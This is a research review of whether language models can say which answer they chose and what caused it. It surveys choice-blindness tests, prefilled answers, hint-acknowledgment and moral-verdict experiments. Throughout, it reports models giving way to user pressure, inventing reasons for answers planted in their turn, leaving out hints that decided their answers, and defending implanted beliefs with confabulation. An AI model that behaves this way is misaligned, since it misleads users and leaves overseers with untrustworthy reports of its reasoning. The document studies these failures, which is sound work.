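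In another condition, the models first answered with only a letter and no reasons. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest increase, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models stayed near perfect, and one got better at catching the claim. Wu's abstract describes blindness as surging "from near-zero to over 50%" when the reasoning is removed, but that is the worst case, not the typical model's result.

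Wu may be right to conclude that some models only check the user's claim against their own written reasons, while others go back to the two replies, but these results don't establish it. Even a bare "B" contradicts "you preferred Response A", so the models that accepted the claim had access to evidence against it. They may have given the user's word more weight than a single letter, or taken the message as a request to argue for A. A model can also object without remembering anything, by reading the letter or by judging the pair again and getting the same result.

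Wu also reports that models were easier to mislead when their preference was weak, but Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with human annotators' choice, which is at best a rough guide to how firmly the model held it. All the pairs were ordinary chatbot replies rather than moral cases, so the figures may not apply to judgments about blame.

### When the user pushes back

Wu also tested open pressure, in which the user credited the model with its real choice but called the other reply "much better" and asked the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. Wu left out the other two models because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false claim.

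Models that reliably corrected a false statement about their choice still gave up that choice when a user disagreed with it. Losing track of what they had chosen can't be the reason they gave it up.

It is less clear how bad this is, because the question was which of two replies would serve a user better, and a user's opinion is some evidence about that. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used questions with a right answer, such as which of two numbers is a city's latitude. They told the model what another model had answered and how accurate that adviser was, so they could calculate how much the advice should have changed the model's confidence. When Google's Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its own first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while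 agreeing advice moved it by roughly the right amount. So at least one model gives disagreement too much weight, even when it is given the adviser's stated accuracy.

Whether a model accurately reports the origins of its verdict depends on how it explains the verdict after switching. If the woman with the diary objects to being blamed and the model then excuses her, "you persuaded me" would be a fair account of the cause, but a new explanation that cites her good intentions and omits her objection would not. Wu scored whether models accepted the other answer but did not score whether they admitted why.

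### Attachment to an answer shown as one's own

Kumaran and colleagues also found the opposite tendency, for Gemma to keep an answer it could see. In some conditions the second prompt showed Gemma its first answer, and in others it showed "xx" instead. Hiding the answer wouldn't work with human participants, who would remember what they had said. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice.

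This attachment depended on whose answer Gemma was told it was. When the researchers said the visible answer came from another model of similar size, Gemma switched to a different answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when they hid the answer.

The researchers also checked whether Gemma was just copying the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma departed from the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was still using the question. But it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged over different kinds of advice. Moral verdicts are rarely as plainly wrong as calling 37 even, so a planted verdict would probably be harder to reject.

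In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a model treat something as its own by asking models to rate the same action, such as a code change, at different positions in a conversation. Models rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written it.

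Kumaran and colleagues did get a large effect from a statement about authorship, but they told the model that the answer was not its own. This may weaken a model's attachment to an answer, even if crediting the model with an answer doesn't create attachment. If so, Wu's method is a fairly weak version of the trick used on people, because it only asserts that the model made the choice and leaves in place the earlier text that contradicts this, which a stronger version would change.

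### Replacing the answer itself

Some developer interfaces let a developer write all or part of the model's turn, which is called prefilling. The model then continues as if the words were its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses prefilling to test whether models can detect tampering with their earlier output.

The researchers wrote about 1,500 questions on everyday tastes, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. In one version, they inserted a complete answer favoring the other option into the model's earlier turn. A user then asked for one final answer. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Of the methods so far, this is the closest to the slip of paper on the clipboard, because the conversation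 record now matches the false choice.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close to chance at spotting these planted answers when it had to reply at once. Its accuracy rose to between 69% and 72% when it could reason first, or when the question described in detail how such tampering works. These figures average its accuracy on tampered and untampered conversations, so guessing would score 50%. They aren't comparable with the human detection rates, because the question raised the possibility of tampering, while the people in the park had no such warning.

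In 28% of trials, Opus went back to its usual preference but still said that all of the earlier text was its own. This partly resembles how people seem to keep a trace of a swapped choice, but a model can return to its usual answer without any such trace by answering the question again from scratch.

In one example that Wang and colleagues picked out, Opus invented the kind of reason that choice blindness produces in people. The researchers had planted an answer in favor of open-plan offices. Opus then chose a cozy private nook and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." It had never given that first answer, so it was supplying a motive for a choice the researchers had made.

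When Opus did detect a planted earlier answer, it mostly cited clues in the text. In 69% of these cases it said the writing didn't sound like its own, and in 50% it said the earlier answer contradicted the later one. Claude models were also much better at detecting planted text that another model had reworded. A model could use such clues without remembering what it had originally written.

### Altering the internal state to match

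While a model processes a text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, which it can use in later steps. The activations follow from the text, as Shkolnikov says, but they can contain information that the text doesn't state, such as what the model was about to say. In principle, a model could use this information to check whether an answer was really its own.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice when they are credited with a word they did not choose. Lindsey asked a model to read a sentence and say which word came to mind, but prefilled its reply with a random word, such as "bread". In the next message, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

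Lindsey then reran the conversation, but added the pattern of activations for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the planted word appeared. Lindsey had found this pattern by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. With the pattern added, the model became more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. In one example, it noticed that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. In another, it confidently gave a more plausible explanation.

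This experiment is closer to the human one than Wu's, because nothing in the conversation contradicts the false answer and the model can't look up what it really said. It has to decide whether the word was its own, and then account for it. In one respect the test goes further than choice blindness, which alters the record but not the person's memory. A better comparison might be the dragged-cursor experiment, where the researchers also faked the evidence of how a choice was made.

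Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. One control added the pattern for a random word, to check whether any disturbance would make the model more likely to accept the planted word. Another added the right pattern after the planted word, while the model read the question about it, and this didn't have a similar effect. This suggests that the model's response depended on its activations from before the planted word, not just on the concept of bread being active when it was asked. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and appeared only when Lindsey added the pattern at certain depths in the network.

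It is harder to say what those earlier activations represent. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from the model working out afresh what it would have answered to the model recalling an actual intention. The added pattern may have created something like an intention to say "bread". Or it may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that the word looked like a natural response when the model reconsidered it. Lindsey checked that models could still copy the sentence correctly, so they hadn't misread it, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

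The test without the added pattern is also rather easy, because a random word after an unrelated sentence is an odd thing to say. Similarly, a participant in the face experiment would surely have objected to a photograph that didn't show a face. Models that disown "bread" might still accept a planted verdict that they could well have given.

Models can also invent explanations when they are wrong about what the user asked for. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found that models implanted with a false belief about the user's request sometimes defended the belief by supposing that the user had made a mistake.

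### Forgetting, giving way and inventing reasons

Suppose a model has excused the woman with the diary, and someone then gets it to argue that she was to blame. The model may have been unable to tell that the second verdict was not its own. Researchers can test for this by editing the model's earlier turn to say that she was to blame. Falsely telling the model that it blamed her while its original answer is still visible mostly doesn't test for this, because the model can check what it said by reading the conversation.

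The model may instead have had its real verdict available and given way to the user. In that case it should still be able to report what it first said if asked, which would distinguish yielding from forgetting. A reliable record of the conversation would help a model that forgets, but it would do little for one that abandons its judgment as soon as a user disapproves.

A model can invent reasons with or without either of the other two failures. It might correctly recall that it excused the woman, stand by that under pressure, and still be wrong about why it did so. Wu's acceptance rates don't measure this, because correcting the user shows that a model knows which answer it gave, not what caused it. Inventing reasons is the most important of the three failures for the question of origins, and so far the evidence for it consists mostly of individual examples.

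### A test on moral verdicts

No one appears to have published a full choice blindness test of a model's moral verdicts. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), eight models saw an earlier answer to a moral dilemma, credited to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. No model followed the answer more when it was credited to the user than when it was credited to the model itself. This fits what Kumaran and colleagues found about attachment, but the experiment measures how much the supposed author affects whether a model follows an answer, not whether the model notices a false credit. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of how models respond to pressure, in which a model is shown its real first verdict and a persuasive argument against it, then asked whether it has changed its mind.

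Most of what a proper test needs already exists. Researchers would need cases on which the model's verdict is stable, which they could find by asking about each case in several phrasings, as Wang and colleagues did. Stability matters because a model that blames the woman in 20% of runs might have written a planted verdict of blame itself.

They would also need cases where either verdict is defensible. Wang and colleagues left moral dilemmas out of their questions, and they warn that a model may reject planted text because it clashes with the model's trained character, without recognizing that someone else wrote it. So a model that disowns a verdict in favor of torture hasn't shown much self-knowledge. The diary case would be a better test because reasonable people could disagree about it.

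Researchers should put the planted verdict in the model's own turn and make it sound like the model, perhaps by using text the model wrote in another conversation when asked to argue that side. Some versions should include reasons and others only the verdict, because this difference mattered so much for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers should ask "Why did you judge her that way?" before they mention tampering, because mentioning it makes the model more likely to question where the verdict came from. They would also need conversations that keep the real verdict, and others with planted text that agrees with it, to identify a model that disowns every verdict it is shown. They should also plant the same verdict under another adviser's name, and separately test the effect of openly pressuring the model.

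Asking the model later about a similar case would show whether the planted verdict had shifted its judgment, as planted answers shifted people's political opinions. Any shift in the model should end with the conversation, unlike the shift in people, because chatting doesn't change a model's weights and a new conversation starts without the planted text.

The most informative step would be a blind comparison, like the Lund group's, of the model's reasons for planted verdicts and for verdicts it actually gave. If readers couldn't tell the two sets of reasons apart, a convincing explanation of why the woman was to blame would not be evidence that the model had ever blamed her.

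## Do models say which part of a prompt changed their answer?

A model can correctly identify the answer it gave but leave out what led to it. Causes are easiest to check when researchers add them to the prompt themselves. Suppose a model answers B to an exam question, but answers C once the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favors C. The professor's opinion changed the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

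Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues like this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Suggested answers and other biasing features shifted the models' answers on a range of reasoning tasks, but the models' chains of thought didn't mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A longer chain of thought was not a sign of candor, since those that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it.

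*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts both studies and repeats the second on twelve open-weight models (ones anyone can download). Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so not all reasoning models frequently omit the hints. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to their own earlier answers, doing so 35.5% of the time. Three ways of deciding what counts as acknowledgment gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases, so small differences between models mean little.

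These studies measure how often a model fails to mention a hint that changed its answer, but not how often it credits a hint that had no effect. A model that attributed every answer to the hint would therefore get a perfect score, even though a reader couldn't use its explanations to tell which answers the hint had changed.

### Scoring both kinds of error

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) turned the removal test into a measure of both errors. They asked models trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, adding a user's suggestion such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They also told the models to end each response with a line naming any information the answer depended on, or "none".

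To find out whether the suggestion mattered, the researchers asked the same question four more times without it. If the model had originally given some other answer, they labeled the suggestion non-influential. If the model had given the suggested answer, they labeled the suggestion influential when at most one of the four new answers matched it, and non-influential when at least three did. They left out cases where exactly two matched.

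Two rates then describe the model's reports. The hit rate is the share of influential cases in which the model credits the suggestion. The correct-silence rate is the share of non-influential cases in which it doesn't. Balanced accuracy is their mean:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (hit rate + correct-silence rate)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 credited the suggestion in 55% of influential cases and 23% of non-influential ones. It therefore correctly did not credit it in 77% of non-influential cases, which gives a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.55 + 0.77) = 0.66. A model that always credits the suggestion scores ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.50, as does one that never credits it. Flipping a coin also scores 0.50 on average. Plain accuracy would be misleading because only 270 of GPT-5.5's roughly 3,400 cases were influential, so a model that wrote "none" every time would be right more than 90% of the time.

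GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the eleven frontier models in the study. The table gives six of them.

| Model | Credits influential suggestions | Credits non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
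| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models acknowledged a suggestion's influence in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it changed their answer. GPT-5 mini over-reported influence, crediting suggestions almost as often when they made no difference as when they did. When Zhou and colleagues looked beyond the final line of the responses, they found an acknowledgment in at most 3% of the influential cases they rechecked for any frontier model.

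Wrong suggestions rarely changed these models' answers. Depending on the model, they did so in 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about misconceptions. So a user who offers a wrong guess will usually get an independent answer, but when the guess does change the answer, the model probably won't report that it did.

Whether a model credited an influence also depended on its source. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8% of influential user suggestions, but 92% of influential answer keys placed in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the conversation. It never credited a key that hadn't influenced its answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never credited an influential key, but there were only 8 and 14 such cases, respectively. A general inability to trace answers back to the prompt therefore can't fully explain why Gemini so rarely credited user suggestions.

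An outsider could do better than most of these self-reports with a crude rule that assumes the suggestion mattered whenever the answer matches it. On the answers of small open-weight models, this rule scored between 0.76 and 0.89. It works because a model rarely gives a suggested wrong answer by coincidence. But among answers that match the suggestion, the rule can't distinguish those the suggestion influenced from those it didn't, so it scores 0.50. These are the cases where a user most needs the model's own account, since she can see that the model agrees with her but not whether it would have agreed without her suggestion. The frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on these cases.

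In case the models had misunderstood the instruction, the researchers gave three small open-weight models a stricter one, which was to name information only if their answer would have been different without it. This mostly changed how readily the models credited suggestions in general. Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, now credited 78% to 97% of influential suggestions, depending on the set of questions, but also 44% to 46% of non-influential ones. Training on the labels from removal tests helped far more than rewording the request.

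### Causes that removal misses

A suggestion can contribute to an answer without changing it. If a user suggests that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the model would have given that answer anyway, so the removal test labels the suggestion non-influential. But the suggestion may still have made the model more confident, or the model may have relied on it in this conversation and on its own memory in others. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change in the answer.

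One of their cases shows how this can penalize an honest report. A small model they had trained for the task didn't recognize the phrase "Quality Vandal" in a question, and its reasoning followed a search result in the prompt. It then credited the search result for its answer. But the model gave the same answer in three of four runs without that result, so the scoring counted its report as an error. The report was about a single run, but the label is based on whether the model usually needs the search result to give that answer.

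The scoring rule also misses influence that pushes the answer away from the user's view. If a user's wrong guess prompts a model to correct her, the guess has affected the answer, but the rule labels the guess non-influential because the answer doesn't match it. This could matter quite a lot for moral verdicts. Suppose the woman who read her flatmate's diary insists that she did nothing wrong, and her insistence makes the model judge her more harshly. A rule that counts only agreement with her would miss this effect, but comparing the rates of blame with and without her remark would reveal it.

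Some other errors come from judging whether two answers match. When asked what "keep fallin' on my head" in the song, a model said "rain" in three runs without a suggestion and "raindrops" in one. The judge treated these as different answers, so the suggestion "Raindrops" counted as influential. Such mistakes seem too rare to explain the low scores. When human annotators reviewed 100 cases in which a model's report disagreed with the label, they questioned the label in only 8.

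### Leaving something out without being unable to say it

A model that doesn't mention a hint may have no information about the hint's effect, or it may have the information and leave it out. These cases need different remedies, and readers can't tell them apart from the final answer alone.

The chain of thought gives some evidence on this question. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which the twelve open-weight models had chosen a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. One extreme was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which used such words in its reasoning in 93% of its 819 cases but never in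 its answers.

In many cases, then, the model had written about the hint shortly before composing an answer that didn't mention it, so information about the hint was available to it. But Young's figures don't show that the models knew why they answered as they did. Some of the search words, such as "source" and "pattern", can easily appear in long reasoning for unrelated reasons. A model can also discuss a professor's opinion without recognizing that the opinion decided its answer. Since Young counted every case where the model chose the hinted wrong answer, the total may also include mistakes that the model would have made without any hint.

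The difference between mentioning a suggestion and crediting it with changing the answer probably also explains why models seem to report user suggestions better in this study than in the work of Zhou and colleagues. Models that followed the professor mentioned the professor's authority in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time, which is much easier than acknowledging that they would have answered differently without the suggestion. When the hint was improperly obtained information, such as a leaked answer key, the words that revealed it appeared only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases. Young suggests that training that rewards only the final answer may teach models to omit anything that would look suspicious from it. This is plausible, but the study didn't vary the training, so it remains a guess.

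Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling such omissions unfaithful. They argue that a model's computation is spread across a whole network, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false. To support this, they took chains of thought that hadn't mentioned a hint and replaced each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and about 60% in one. The reasoning had helped to produce those answers even though it left out the hint.

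They also sampled many chains of thought for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion and each batch had 16 samples, the chance reached almost 0.9 for one small Gemma model but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. Extra samples made hardly any difference for hints hidden in metadata or in black squares beside the right answers.

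This is good evidence that the Gemma model could mention the professor, but not that it usually would. If each sample had an independent one in ten chance of mentioning the professor, 16 samples would give an 81% chance of at least one mention. A user sees only one response. For someone who wants to know where an answer came from, an explanation that leaves out the deciding factor is about as misleading as a false one.

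### Explanations that help predict behavior

The results so far look rather bad for self-explanations, but a different test is more favorable. Mayne and colleagues, whose swerving-car example appeared earlier, measured how much a model's explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do next.

The researchers gave a model a short description, such as a patient's age, chest pain and blood pressure. The model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. The researchers then chose a second patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two respects. Another model, the predictor, saw the first answer and had to guess what the first model would say about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers did this for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, and averaged the results of five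 predictors.

An explanation has less room to help when the predictor is already doing well, so they divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which removed about 35% of their errors. This share, called the normalized gain, ranged from 11% to 37% across the models. By subject, it ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas about who should die in a car crash to 43% for diabetes cases.

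Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family (a series of related models). Models' own explanations still helped more in all five families, but not by much. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%. An explanation from another model that saw the same case and gave the same answer therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

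Without explanations, the predictors expected the model to change its answer too often. Explanations reduced this error by between a third and a half, but part of the benefit may come from confident explanations making the first answer seem settled, rather than from predictors learning the model's reasons. The stronger predictors gained only about 5 points of accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones, because they guessed better to begin with.

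In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation was what the researchers call "highly misleading", meaning that every predictor who read it guessed wrong. The rate was highest for the smallest models and between about 6% and 9% for the leading ones. GPT-5.2's explanation in the swerving-car dilemma was among the highly misleading ones.

Explanations can improve predictions even though models rarely report following a suggestion. The patient descriptions contain only considerations that a doctor might cite, and an explanation scores well if it conveys roughly how the model weighs them. A user's guess about a trivia question isn't that sort of consideration, so an explanation can leave it out and still be right about everything else.

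In the diary case, one explanation could do well on the first test and badly on the second. "Her intentions were good" would help an observer predict the effect of deleting the woman's worry, but not the effect of moving the story into the third person. It would help on average across many changes to the story, yet count as an omission in a removal test on who tells the story. People, too, seem to report the considerations they attend to better than they report other influences.

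### Explanations of ordinary behavior

Trivia questions with planted guesses and tables of patients differ from what people usually ask chatbots. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behavior in responses to real users' prompts, where nobody had planted a cause. An AI agent read 30 responses to the same prompt and picked out something surprising. It then edited the prompt in different ways and collected new responses to see which edits made the behavior go away.

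In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

Another case closely resembles the stocking experiment. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought described the show as having been a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Fame may have played some part, but the model's reasoning left out the show's position on the list, which mattered most.

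Karvonen and colleagues then ran a prediction test much like that of Mayne and colleagues. A predictor read the conversation and judged whether an edit would change how often the behavior occurred. Some predictors also read the model's own explanation of its behavior. Explanations from two Qwen models without special training in explaining themselves did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8.

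The researchers suggest that this result differs from the earlier positive one because the tasks differ. A classification based on a few listed features is probably easier to explain than a strange mistake in a long conversation. How the cases were selected also matters, as it did for Nisbett and Wilson. The agent looked specifically for behavior that seemed surprising, so the result is only weak evidence of how often self-explanations fail when the request is ordinary and the causes of the answer are obvious.

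Reading a model's activations didn't help either. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe in words what a model's activations represent. Opus scored about 0.81 at telling the edits that changed Gemma's behavior from those that didn't, with or without the tools, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One tool's output often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but it described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. For now, an auditor who doubts a model's explanation will learn more by editing the prompt and running it again.

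The wording of the question also affects how often the model credits a cue. In a further test, the researchers planted cues in exam questions and asked Qwen3-8B to explain its answers in two ways. When they asked why it had given its answer, it cited the cue in 9% of cases where the cue had influenced the answer and 1% of cases where it had not. When they asked whether its answer would change without the cue, it said yes in 99% of cases in both groups. Balanced accuracy was close to chance for both questions, at 0.54 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

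The much larger Qwen3.5-397B instead mostly answered no to the second question. It answered yes in 19% of influential cases and 1% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.59. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the same transcripts, answered yes in 62% and 3%, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.80. Claude thus identified what had influenced Qwen more accurately than Qwen did, although the design may have helped. Answers that the cue hadn't changed were more likely to be correct, so a strong model could partly guess whether the cue had mattered by checking whether the answer was right.

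## Do the moral reasons models give match what moves their verdicts?

Moral cases are in one way a harder test of self-explanation than trivia questions, because models are trained on so much moral argument that they can give a plausible reason for almost any verdict. If a woman reads her flatmate's diary because she is worried, a model can cite his privacy to blame her or her worry to excuse her. Both facts are in the story whichever verdict the model gives.

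To test whether a model's stated reasons match what affects its verdicts, researchers have to run something like a removal test, then check whether the model's explanation names what they changed. Most research on moral verdicts stops after the first step, so it shows what affects a model's verdicts but not whether the model can report it accurately.

### Editing a quarrel

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tests on a large scale what changes models' moral verdicts. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash edit each one in eleven ways meant to preserve the conflict. Two reviewers read 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the original conflict. Four other models then judged every version, usually by saying whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

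| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial changes, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| One line meant to win sympathy or invite blame | 10.8% |
| First-person rewrite without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Third-person rewrite without the forum's language | 27.3% |

Some of these changes are due to chance. When the researchers ran the unedited posts three times, between 4% and 13% of posts, depending on the model, got more than one verdict. They conclude that the trivial edits changed verdicts no more often than this. The comparison makes the models look slightly more consistent than they are, because an unedited post had three chances to show a disagreement and an edited post had only one. The two rewrites clearly changed verdicts more often than chance would.

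Both rewrites turned a Reddit post into a general ethical question, and much of the effect in the last row may come from that. The first-person rewrite kept the same narrator and still changed 21.3% of verdicts, so the last row doesn't measure only the effect of who tells the story, which matters so much in the diary case.

When the researchers added a single line to the narrator's account saying that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone rose by 4.3 percentage points. This isn't obviously a mistake, since a model might reasonably treat other people's reactions as evidence. When the added line was instead "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the share rose by 1.9 points, although the researchers had expected the line to help the narrator.

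The line could backfire, as it did with a post by a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. She asked him to make her some Earl Grey, and he upset her by gently trying to dissuade her. The original post ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced that question with the line about having done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", Qwen2.5 called him "judgmental and unsupportive", and DeepSeek V3 said he had overstepped by trying to influence her decision.

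He had done all of this in the original post too. His nudging may well be a cause of the new verdicts, since a model would be unlikely to blame him if he had just made the tea. But the nudging can't explain why the models blamed him in one version and not the other. The quoted reasons leave out the one thing that changed, and someone reading only the second version would have no way to notice the omission.

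This is one example, quoted only in short extracts, so the full explanation might have mentioned his defense of himself. The researchers counted words that signal confidence, such as "clearly", or doubt, such as "perhaps", but didn't score whether explanations named the edit. Explanations of the third-person versions were more confident, but only by 0.08 words per hundred.

### Changes that arguably should matter

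Narration and trivial details should make no difference to a moral verdict, but many people would defend changing a verdict in response to other details. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took 302 dilemmas in which a person can break a moral rule for some benefit, for instance by killing a gang's leader to save hostages, and wrote up to three variants of each. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do. Another described the victims' suffering vividly, with details such as "terrified screams". The last replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so the hostages became "your family".

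They gave each of 22 models every version 60 times, using three wordings of the question, both orders of the two options and ten repetitions of each combination. From the answers, they estimated how much each variant changed the probability that a model would choose to break the rule.

Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, and nearly all models moved toward breaking the rule. On average, stated benefits moved them most and family ties least. Models that were strict about rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as lenient ones. The order was reversed in a small survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, where family ties moved answers by about 12 points, vivid suffering by about 10 and stated benefits by about 8.

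The reversal is a reason not to assume that a model's explanation is right just because a person would give the same one. Someone who breaks a rule for family and says so is probably describing a strong influence on people in general, but a model that gives the same explanation may be describing a weaker one.

Sauter and Schirmer measure only choices, so their results too show only that the features move verdicts. But their design would suit a test of explanations, because they know what they changed and how much it mattered. If making the hostages family raises a model's rate of rule-breaking from 20% to 30%, and never pushes an answer the other way, then about a third of the rule-breaking answers in the family version depend on the family tie. A model that cited family in all of those answers would overstate its influence, and one that never cited it would omit a real influence. Comparing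 the variants would also be useful. "Because they are your family" is a much more respectable reason than "because you mentioned the screaming", so models might be expected to cite the screaming less often even where it had the same effect.

### Asking for the reasons first

Changing how a model is asked for a verdict can matter as much as changing the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* compared asking for the verdict and then an explanation, asking for the explanation first, and moving the instructions into the system prompt. On 1,200 original and edited posts, any two of these methods gave the same verdict only 67.6% of the time on average. Even on unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts.

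When the models got a post with no instructions, they blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of responses, compared with 38.2% when asked for a verdict first. They gave no verdict in about a fifth of responses to unedited posts. These figures are rougher, because another model had to infer the verdicts from free-form advice, and two human readers doing the same job agreed on only 66% of responses. Still, the drop is large. If the woman with the diary tells a chatbot her story without asking who was at fault, she may get a gentler answer than if she had asked, and she wouldn't learn this from an explanation that talks about her worry.

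In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons models give before deciding with those they give afterwards. They wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. The groups differed in size and in the age, sex, fitness or social status of their members. Dozens of models answered each version.

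The researchers drew up a list of 16 reasons and had Gemini 2.5 Flash identify which ones each answer used. Some were consequentialist, appealing to results such as the number of lives saved. Others were deontological, appealing to duties or principles such as treating everyone equally. The researchers then scored the balance from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist).

| | Reasons, then decision | Decision, then reasons |
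|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Larger group saved, where sizes differed | 79% | 64% |

Models appealed more to consequences when they explained a decision afterwards than when they reasoned first. But their decisions also differed, so the change in reasons isn't strong evidence against their explanations. A model that saves five criminals when it reasons first and one doctor when it decides first should give different reasons, and each set could be faithful to the choice it came with. The evidence would be strong if the decisions had been the same, because two different accounts of the same choice can't both be complete unless the order also changed how the model reached it.

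The averages don't fit that defense well, though. Reasoning before choosing made models save the larger group more often, as weighing consequences would recommend, yet they cited consequences less. The classification may partly explain this, because Samway and colleagues count equality as a deontological reason, and models that said all lives have equal value also tended to save more of them. The balance score also includes cases with equal groups, where the number of lives can't decide the choice. Comparing a model's reasons only in cases where it made the same choice in both orders would be more informative.

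Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide before giving reasons rely on associations learned in training, such as those about doctors and criminals, and then justify the decision by its consequences. They support this by comparing models. The share of a given reason in a model's answers predicted how often that model saved the larger group, and predicted it better when the reasons came before the decision. They take this as a sign that reasoning before a decision is more faithful than an explanation after it, but acknowledge that they can't establish causality.

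That reading seems fair but weak. Models that talk more about numbers tend to save larger groups, but this correlation doesn't show that talk of numbers decided any particular case. We should also expect some difference between the two orders, because only reasoning that comes before the decision can influence it. Even that reasoning may omit something that influenced the decision, such as the fact that one of the people was a criminal.

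### High-minded reasons and ordinary choices

Another way to look for rationalization is to check whether a model's reasons fit its choice. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. At stage 1, people argue from fear of punishment. At stage 4, typical of adults, they argue from law and social order, and at stages 5 and 6 from social contracts and universal principles.

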